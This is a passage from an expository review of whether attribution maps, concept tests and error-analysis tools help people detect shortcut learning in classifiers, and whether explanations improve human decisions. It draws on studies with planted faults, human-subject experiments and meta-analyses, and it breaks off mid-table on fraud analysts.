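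Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network also shows that a heat map need not highlight every tag in a picture. But a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it, and stronger evidence comes from removing the tag and running the model again.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried a more systematic search, which they call spectral relevance analysis. Software sorts the heat maps of a whole class into groups of similar maps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For the horses there were four groups: horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding scenery. For aeroplanes, they found that the neural network had a fault of its own. It accepted only square images, so other pictures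 had padding added at the edges, which in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and its output changed strongly when they changed the padding method. They had missed this fault when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

The padding case is good evidence that attributions can lead people to a fault nobody suspected. But it is only one success, and it does not show how often such a search would miss a fault.

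### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models from similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

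The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, for example by showing that simpler models failed in the same way. They then used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges.

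To test whether the models relied on side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Both effects were larger than the effects of swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top border of an image also raised the odds, so the models were using the patient's position as well.

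In this case the test on new hospitals exposed the failure, the saliency maps suggested causes, and the edited images confirmed them. The maps were needed because a drop in accuracy does not show which part of the image is responsible. Testing on outside data can also miss shortcuts that exist in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a model that relied on either might stay accurate at a new hospital for the wrong reason.

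Some shortcuts in such data have no location that a heat map could mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the dataset instead of the finished model, using classifiers each designed to detect one property, such as image sharpness. If a classifier separates positive from negative cases better than chance, its property is available as a shortcut. The method found that both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but that neither was in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

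### Starting from the model's mistakes

Practitioners can also begin with the cases that a model gets wrong and look for what they have in common. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, built a tool called Barlow for this. It looks for groups of images that score highly on two measures:

- **Error rate.** The share of the group's images that the model misclassifies.
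- **Error coverage.** The share of all the model's errors that fall in the group.

Barlow forms the groups by running the images through a second network, trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the features inside such networks are easier to visualise. It then fits a small decision tree that uses these features to predict which images the model under study will get wrong. The practitioner sees the feature at each split as a set of example images, heat maps, and copies of the images that exaggerate the feature. A standard network had an error rate of 30.9% on photographs of purses. The rate was 41.8% on the photographs where a feature that seemed to represent buckles was weak, and this group contained 64% of the errors.

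Singla and colleagues tried Barlow with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each spent an hour examining two image classes. All could describe the features behind the errors in at least one class, and ten could do so in both. One practitioner noticed that a feature for seat belts looked like a hair detector. Most wanted to collect more varied data, and they generally rated the tool useful.

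These results show that practitioners can form sensible hypotheses with Barlow, but not that the hypotheses are right. The study had no planted fault to find, no comparison group, and no retrained model to show that a proposed repair worked. Singla and colleagues also chose each participant's first class from five whose features online workers had found easy to describe. There is even less evidence for a newer tool of this type. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared it with its predecessor, and all preferred the new version.

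Unlike attributions, error analysis is also limited to finding shortcuts that sometimes fail on the data at hand. A model trained on the SBA loans gets its test cases right because of the leaked loan term, so a list of its errors would probably lead the practitioner to look at something other than the term. An attribution would at least show that the term mattered a great deal.

### Four planted faults and 54 testers

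Attributions look less useful in controlled experiments than in the famous cases. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted four types of fault in image classifiers and examined 15 attribution methods. They compared the attribution maps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

| Fault | What the researchers did | What the attributions showed |
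|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Most methods marked the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps of a mislabelled image looked much the same as when its label was correct (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Reset weights | Randomized the network from the top layer down | Guided Backprop and related methods hardly changed |
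| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps often resembled those of a network trained on clothing, though the pixel rankings were mostly unrelated |

The result for the spurious background is the most favourable, but it depends on which ideal map the methods are compared with. Against a map that marks the whole background and nothing else, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored below 0.08. Against a second ideal, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But the second ideal incorporates each method's own map of the background without the animal, so a high score mainly shows that the method treats the background the same way whether or not an animal is in front of it.

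Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings depended on the model and on the type of map:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
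|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers also firmly rejected a model whose top layer had random weights and a model tested on dog breeds it had not been trained on. They said this was mostly because the predictions were wrong, which a tester who knows the breeds can see without a heat map.

The attributions did influence testers in one case, the spurious background, where most said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. All the testers saw attributions, so it is unknown how a group with only the predictions would have rated this model. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about.

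### Measuring the detection of unknown signals

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted and where to look for it, but a practitioner with a new model lacks that knowledge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore asked whether explanations would reveal a signal to someone who did not know it existed.

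They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small text tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model f had learned to connect a signal with class j, they defined a spurious score:

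spurious score = P( f(x with the signal added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other age groups. If adding the tag moves 90 of them to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared the attribution maps of the two types of model in three ways, again with SSIM:

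- **Known spurious signal detection.** The spurious model's map of an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern.** The two models' maps of an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because a practitioner who never sees the signal would get no hint that anything is wrong.
- **False alarm.** The two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model looks as suspicious as the spurious one.

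The ranges below cover all three types of image. The gradient methods are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Signal and measure | Gradient methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
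| Blur, false alarm | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can show a visible signal to someone who knows about it, fail on the blur, and do not reveal unknown signals. The first two conclusions fit these scores. However, an appendix table gives much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison of blurred hand X-rays with the ideal map.

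The scores do not support the third conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and the gradient methods' cause-for-concern scores lie almost entirely in that range. By this measure, the spurious model's maps of ordinary images look different from the normal model's, which could serve as a warning. Only the Guided Backprop scores fit the conclusion.

The low scores are not evidence that the gradient methods work, either. Interpreting them requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are. The study of heart recordings found that networks differing only in their random seed can produce quite different maps. If two normal models also scored 0.37, the same score between a normal and a spurious model could not be attributed to the tag. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each type with different seeds, so they could have made this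 comparison, but they do not report it.

### The objection from Cardozo and colleagues

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) also objected that these measures cannot show whether an explanation contains any information. They made ideal heat maps for a simple task with a planted stripe and compared them with heat maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990 on the three measures, and the noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996.

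Those figures are hard to reconcile with Adebayo and colleagues' calibration, in which two images of random noise had an SSIM below 0.001. SSIM depends on settings such as the assumed range of pixel values, so the two groups probably computed it differently. If so, labels such as "weak" and "moderate" do not mean the same thing from one study to another.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, in which a second classifier takes the place of the practitioner:

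1. Train 100 models that rely on a spurious signal and 100 that do not.
2. Compute explanations for 70 models of each type, and train the second classifier to tell from an explanation which type of model it came from.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. A score of 0.5 is chance.

Because the classifier sees many normal models, it has to learn differences that go beyond the ordinary variation between them. This provides the baseline that the earlier study lacked. The researchers tested three signals (a small square, a stripe and added noise) in two collections of computer-generated shapes. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one collection and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. It scored 0.68 to 0.89 with lists of influential training examples and 0.57 to 0.74 with a method that extracts concepts. On the second collection,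 the classifier detected the fault from heat maps almost every time, even for images that did not contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

So explanations can contain information about a fault even when people cannot see it there. This does not yet help someone with a single suspect model, because the second classifier had learned from 140 models, each labelled as having the fault or not. To build such a detector, a practitioner must already know which signal to plant.

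### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

The dispute about similarity scores does not affect the other half of the 2022 study, in which people judged the models. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, of whom 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the others no warning. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, using either one of three types of explanation or the predictions alone.

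The first type was SmoothGrad, the second was a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and the third was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines. The user collects example images of the concept, such as floppy ears, and TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate them from other images using the network's internal values. This gives a direction in those values that represents the concept. TCAV measures how the score for a class changes as the values move in that direction.

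| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not reliably reject the spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. Their median ratings were 3, one point below those of the group that saw only predictions. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop a company from releasing a model. With a warning, only the participants who used TCAV rejected the model. Participants who received the warning but saw only predictions still gave it a 4, so the warning alone did not lower ratings.

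Medians are a crude summary, and doubt is hard to separate from rejection. In the 2020 study, a median of 2 for the spurious background counted as uncertainty because the answers varied so much. The pattern is still plausible, because viewers of a SmoothGrad map have to notice a bright area and work out what it means, while TCAV gives a number for a named concept.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

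TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has already named, which is both its advantage and its limit. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the spurious hand model on the concept of the tag, TCAV revealed that the model relied on it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results did not differ detectably from those of a normal model. They also tried software that cuts images into segments and proposes these as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images examined and was ineffective on the stripes and the blur.

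The other tools also depend on the practitioner's luck or prior knowledge. A heat map can reveal the source tag only if the practitioner opens an image that has one and requests the map for the class that the tag predicts. A list of influential training images raises suspicion only if the test image has a tag and the practitioner notices that the training images have one too. The chance of coming across a tagged image depends on how common the tag is. It appeared on a fifth of the horse photographs, so ten chosen at random would include at least one tagged image 89% of the time. If it had appeared on one in a hundred, the chance would be about 10%.

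*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that none of the attribution methods tested helped people understand a model's failures, and that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict how useful the explanations were. It suggests that attribution maps show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features of those parts. For example, a map that highlights a dog's whole body is the same whether the model uses the dog's shape, the colour of its coat or the sharpness of the photograph.

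A practitioner who already suspects a particular signal can test it more directly than with an explanation tool, by adding the signal to some images and counting how many predictions change. The spurious score is calculated this way. Lapuschkin and colleagues did much the same by pasting the source tag onto a Ferrari, and DeGrave and colleagues by swapping side markers. Explanation tools are therefore least necessary for known faults, where the evidence that the tools work is best. They could add the most for unknown faults, by suggesting what to test, but the experiments with people are discouraging in that case.

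### Automated searches

Some recent work automates the search, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by sorting heat maps into groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into labelled segments, such as eyes, and adds up each label's importance over many images. To test this method, the researchers trained networks on data with different shares of watermarked pictures and computed maps for the same watermarked test images. The watermark stood out clearly once it was on about 15% of the training pictures, which is some evidence against Clark and colleagues' view that training hardly affects such maps. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of labels themselves, so the test is closer to confirming a known fault than to discovering one.

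*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for recurring sounds in the explanations of a classifier's predictions and puts them into words, so a person does not have to guess the shortcut in advance. In a small test, the researchers planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The pipeline named three of the four precisely and described the fourth, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut.

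Liu and Yang (2026) compared an elaborate tool with a plain one in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability, using data on about 11,700 stroke patients, and made 24 faulty copies by adding one of three flaws to each copy's output. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, for example turning a risk of 50% into 27%. Others reversed the effect of an established risk factor or added a sudden step in predicted risk at some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model that could run calculations and query the models but not look inside them. It audited every model three times without being told that any contained planted flaws.

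The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing it only in the three runs on one model. A script that used only queries found all 24 flaws. Both had help. Liu and Yang wrote the script with the three types of flaw in mind and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model had to report problems as a subgroup, a reversed direction or a step, the forms the planted flaws took. Neither result shows how well the method would find an unexpected type of flaw.

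The language model also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check by program, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. In a later analysis, most of the failed reports turned out to describe real steps that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model being examined. Liu and Yang could separate the three kinds of report only by querying that model again.

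## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

In most experiments with explanation tools, researchers show people a series of cases, such as loan applications or photographs, together with a model's predictions, and measure how many cases they get right. They do not ask people to find faults in the model. If explanations reveal when a model is wrong, people who see them should accept its correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones.

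### The three-arm design

The standard experiment assigns participants at random to one of three groups, or arms. One group decides alone, another sees the model's prediction, and the last sees the prediction and an explanation. Suppose each group judges the same 100 loan applications, and the model is right on 80 of them. The average results, with invented numbers, might be:

| Correct decisions | Alone | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
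|---|---|---|---|
| On the 80 the model gets right | 58 | 72 | 76 |
| On the 20 the model gets wrong | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 82 | 82 |

People who saw the prediction and an explanation outperformed people working alone by 12 points, but people who saw only the prediction did equally well. Without this third group, researchers might have attributed the gain to the explanations. The two assisted groups differed only in whether they saw an explanation, so only the comparison between them isolates its effect.

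In that comparison, total accuracy was the same in both groups, but people with explanations followed the model on 14 of its 20 errors, compared with 10 for people who saw only the prediction. Explanations made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses happened to cancel out. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right on only 60 applications, they would get 74 right with the prediction alone and 69 with the explanation. An experiment therefore has to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions to show whether explanations increase overreliance.

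The model's accuracy matters too. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) aim for a team that does better than either the person or the model alone. They list eight earlier results in which explanations seemed to help people, but the model would have done better alone. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the model reached 87.0%. People can improve in such a task just by copying the model more often, without understanding anything about it.

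### A transparent model that overprices apartments

Explanations may fail to help because they misdescribe the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled this out by showing people the model itself. In four experiments with 3,800 online workers, participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results. Some participants saw these numbers (the clear model), and others saw only the features and the prediction (the black box). The model used either eight features or only two, bathrooms and floor area.

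The formula had an obvious weakness because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, for which every version of the model predicted the same inflated price.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting the error it caused on the three-bathroom apartment, where they stayed closer to the inflated price than people with the black box did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave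 the same result.

The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate every price before they saw the model, which made it possible to measure how far the model changed their minds:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people with a clear model were also no worse at correcting the unusual prices.

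Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the clear model had distracted people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first had drawn their attention back to it. They tested this on 800 more people by warning half of them that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the price when they had no warning. People who were warned made better estimates, and the clear model no longer made a significant difference for them.

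These results support the distraction theory, but the warning also told people which features to question, which is the hardest part of the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. That could help with apartments unlike those in the training data, but not with a fault that affects ordinary ones.

### Teams of people and models

To test whether explanations help people and a model perform better together, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which both were about equally accurate, so that copying the model would not be enough. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. For the reviews, extra bonuses started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn them by always agreeing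 with the model. The experiments included 1,626 online workers, with about 100 in each group.

Every assisted group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME or phrases that one of the researchers selected. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments. One version explained only the predicted answer, another also explained the second most likely answer, and an adaptive version added the second explanation only when the model's confidence was low.

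On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those shown the model's prediction and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those also shown LIME's explanation of the predicted answer were right 88% of the time, not significantly different from 89%. On all three tasks, the assisted groups were more accurate than both the model and unaided people, but no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the prediction and confidence score alone.

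The totals again combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But explanations do not always increase overreliance. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Unaided people had judged most of those reviews correctly, and participants learned the right answer after each review, so they may have noticed the model's obvious mistakes and become more careful.

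The adaptive version made people agree less often with low-confidence predictions, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. In each set of reviews, the model was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence cases. Doubting all the low-confidence predictions would therefore have lost more correct answers than it gained, so people needed to know which ones to doubt.

People's opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to their value. In the adaptive version for beer reviews, 53% of participants found the explanations useful when a researcher had chosen the phrases, compared with 38% when software had chosen them, but accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups.

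### Heat maps and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a neural network's labels for photographs. About half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, made either by GradCAM or by extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw nearest neighbours, the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

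Another group saw heat maps from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the network. This group was a useful control because any benefit from its maps could not come from information about the network's reasoning.

A third of the photographs had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. Its last two columns leave out the adversarial images.

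| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44 | 61.71 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, GradCAM hardly differed from the confidence score alone or from the map that ignored the network. Nearest neighbours did significantly better than both types of map, probably because a mistake is easy to see when the predicted class looks different from the photograph. The network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, but the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

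The order reversed on dog images, and people shown nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score. Two similar breeds can look almost identical to a lay person, so neighbours from the wrong breed made a wrong label look right. On unaltered photographs, people shown neighbours accepted 67% of the wrong labels, compared with 58% for people shown only the score.

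Whether this hurts overall accuracy depends on how often the network is wrong, so the same explanation can look helpful or harmful depending on how many errors the researchers include. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered dog photographs by weighting each type of case by how common it is. The network labels about 71% of these photographs correctly with high confidence, so accepting more labels raises accuracy. Nearest neighbours then gave the highest accuracy, at 82.88%, slightly ahead of an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence (81.14%).

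Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also took the ImageNet test. The six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.00%. These groups are very small, and no expert saw the confidence score alone, so the result cannot show whether either explanation helped them.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three common automatic scores for heat maps predicted people's accuracy. The scores measure how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object. Their correlation with accuracy was at most 0.22 and mostly close to zero. A map that covers the object neatly often doesn't help people decide whether the label is correct.

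### Changing a text model's output

Accepting or rejecting a prediction requires little understanding of the model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) set a task that requires more. They trained models to separate genuine from fake hotel reviews, a distinction people make with only about 60% accuracy, and asked 173 online workers to guess the models' predictions. Participants then had three minutes to edit each review to make the model less confident, without changing the reviewer's opinion. For instance, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add a false complaint about rude staff.

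Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Explanations appeared only during training, so the test measured what people had learned. The control group had no explanations but, like everyone else, could see how the model responded to each edit. This makes the comparison demanding, because the control group could also learn by trial and error.

The main results are for BERT, a neural network for text that classified 89.8% of the reviews correctly. Two groups saw explanations from LIME or Integrated Gradients. Two others saw words highlighted according to the coefficients of a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. One of these last two groups also received a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class.

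| Explanation during training | Predictions guessed correctly | Test predictions reversed | Average fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Linear imitation and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. In the editing test, LIME and Integrated Gradients did not significantly help either, although Integrated Gradients had helped while people could see it. Word lists clearly helped, and the linear imitation without them also seemed to help, though that result was less certain.

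People paid attention to LIME. About two thirds of their first substitutions changed a word among the top 20% that it highlighted, but these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits guided by Integrated Gradients or the linear imitation. The word lists, which were also easier to remember, may have worked better because they described patterns that held across many reviews, while a local explanation leaves the reader to work out which patterns will recur.

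The linear imitation agreed with BERT on only 88.2% of the extra reviews used to build it, so it was not fully faithful. People could still apply what they learned from it to BERT itself. The experiment is less informative about people who keep the tool open while they work, as practitioners normally would.

### What the experiments show on average

Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles in the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. All the studies measured accuracy on classification tasks and compared separate groups of people, so the meta-analysis excludes experiments in which people estimated prices or predicted a model's output.

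Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag converted each result into a standardized mean difference:

standardized difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants differ within the groups. In the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, nearest neighbours beat the confidence score by 3.64 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the two groups was about 7.1 points. The standardized difference is therefore 3.64 / 7.1, or about 0.51. Haag also applied a small correction for studies with few participants.

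People who saw predictions and explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did better than people who saw only predictions by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the predictions. On the scale of the ImageNet experiment, these differences would be about 3.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

The estimate of 0.09 is statistically significant, but it depends partly on weaker studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups, had removed participants afterwards, or might have reported results selectively. The table shows the gain over predictions without explanations for different sets of studies:

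| Studies or explanations | Standardized gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The 17 studies at low risk of bias showed no significant gain. Their interval allows for a small average benefit, but a large one is unlikely. Haag reports p = 0.02 for the studies with some concerns about bias, but their interval includes zero, so one of those figures is probably a mistake. This discrepancy does not affect the general pattern. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

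The lower half of the table compares feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals describe how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. Only feature attributions had a significant gain, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so real differences could have gone undetected. The result does not justify choosing one type over another or show that they are equally good for every task.

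An average can also hide large differences between experiments, called heterogeneity. Haag measured it with I², the share of the variation between results that sampling chance does not explain. I² was 86% for the comparison with people working alone and 50% for the comparison with predictions. Removing five extreme results from the second comparison reduced I² to 15% and left the gain at 0.10. Most experiments therefore showed a similar small effect, while a few showed large benefits or harms.

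The small gain over predictions alone has been fairly stable as the evidence has grown. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) used nine articles and found a gain of 0.59 over people working alone and a non-significant 0.07 over predictions alone. Its estimated range for the true effect in a new experiment comparing explanations with predictions alone was −0.59 to 0.74. An earlier version of Haag's analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 14 articles and also found a gain of 0.09 over predictions alone, which was not quite significant.

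Schemmer and colleagues also found that people given predictions and explanations did much better than people working alone when the data were text (0.72), but not when they were tables (0.01). The difficulty of the task may explain the result for tables, because in seven of the eight comparisons people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The result may therefore not count against tools such as SHAP, which practitioners often use on tables.

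Both meta-analyses pooled overall accuracy, so an average gain near zero could result from opposite effects when the model's predictions were correct and when they were incorrect. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in two of the three tasks they tested.

### Judging cases and judging models

These experiments are weaker evidence about debugging than about everyday decisions. Most participants were lay people recruited online, while practitioners know more about models and can run further tests. Studies of working professionals such as fraud analysts reduce the gap in expertise, but those professionals mostly judge cases rather than models.

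Scoring participants on their accuracy in individual cases also rewards them for accepting correct predictions that the model reached for the wrong reason, which a practitioner debugging the model needs to question. In the SBA data, a participant who rejected a correct prediction because it relied on the leaked loan term would lose a point, while one who trusted the model would gain one.

Haag limited the analysis to explanations for decision support and left out those that developers use to diagnose models, so the gain of 0.09 does not estimate how useful the tools are in debugging. The experiment by Arora and colleagues comes closer to debugging, because its participants had to learn what changes a model's output. They did better with a summary of the whole model than with local attributions. But they were trying to manipulate the model, and they were not asked whether the patterns they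 had learned were faults.

The apartment experiments include an example of successful debugging by the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's coefficients, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their unusual apartments accordingly. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same coefficients made participants less likely to correct the model's overestimates, but participants were estimating one price after another rather than looking for inputs on which the model would fail.

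Overreliance may still carry over to debugging when a practitioner reviews predictions one at a time and treats each sensible-looking explanation as a reason to approve the model. The evidence is mixed, because in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, explanations slightly lowered people's ratings of a model with a spurious signal.

A direct test would adapt the three-arm design to whole models. Practitioners would examine a mix of sound and faulty models using their usual methods, either with or without an explanation tool. The researchers would count how many faulty models each group rejected and how many sound ones it approved.

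## Fraud analysts, doctors and inspectors using explanations

Most experiments on assisted decisions use lay people, but a fraud analyst or a radiologist knows the task and might notice when an explanation points to something irrelevant. Experiments with professionals have had mixed results, ranging from no benefit in fraud review to a large benefit in a factory.

### Three fraud analysts

Online retailers often use a model to score each order for fraud risk. Software approves the safest orders and rejects the riskiest, and analysts review the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional analysts to judge past orders from this middle group. At first the analysts saw only the details of each order, such as the shipping address and billing email. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage they also saw the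 six features that had contributed most to it. These explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which credits the features along an order's path through each decision tree.

The researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent, which means that guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Shown to the analysts | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
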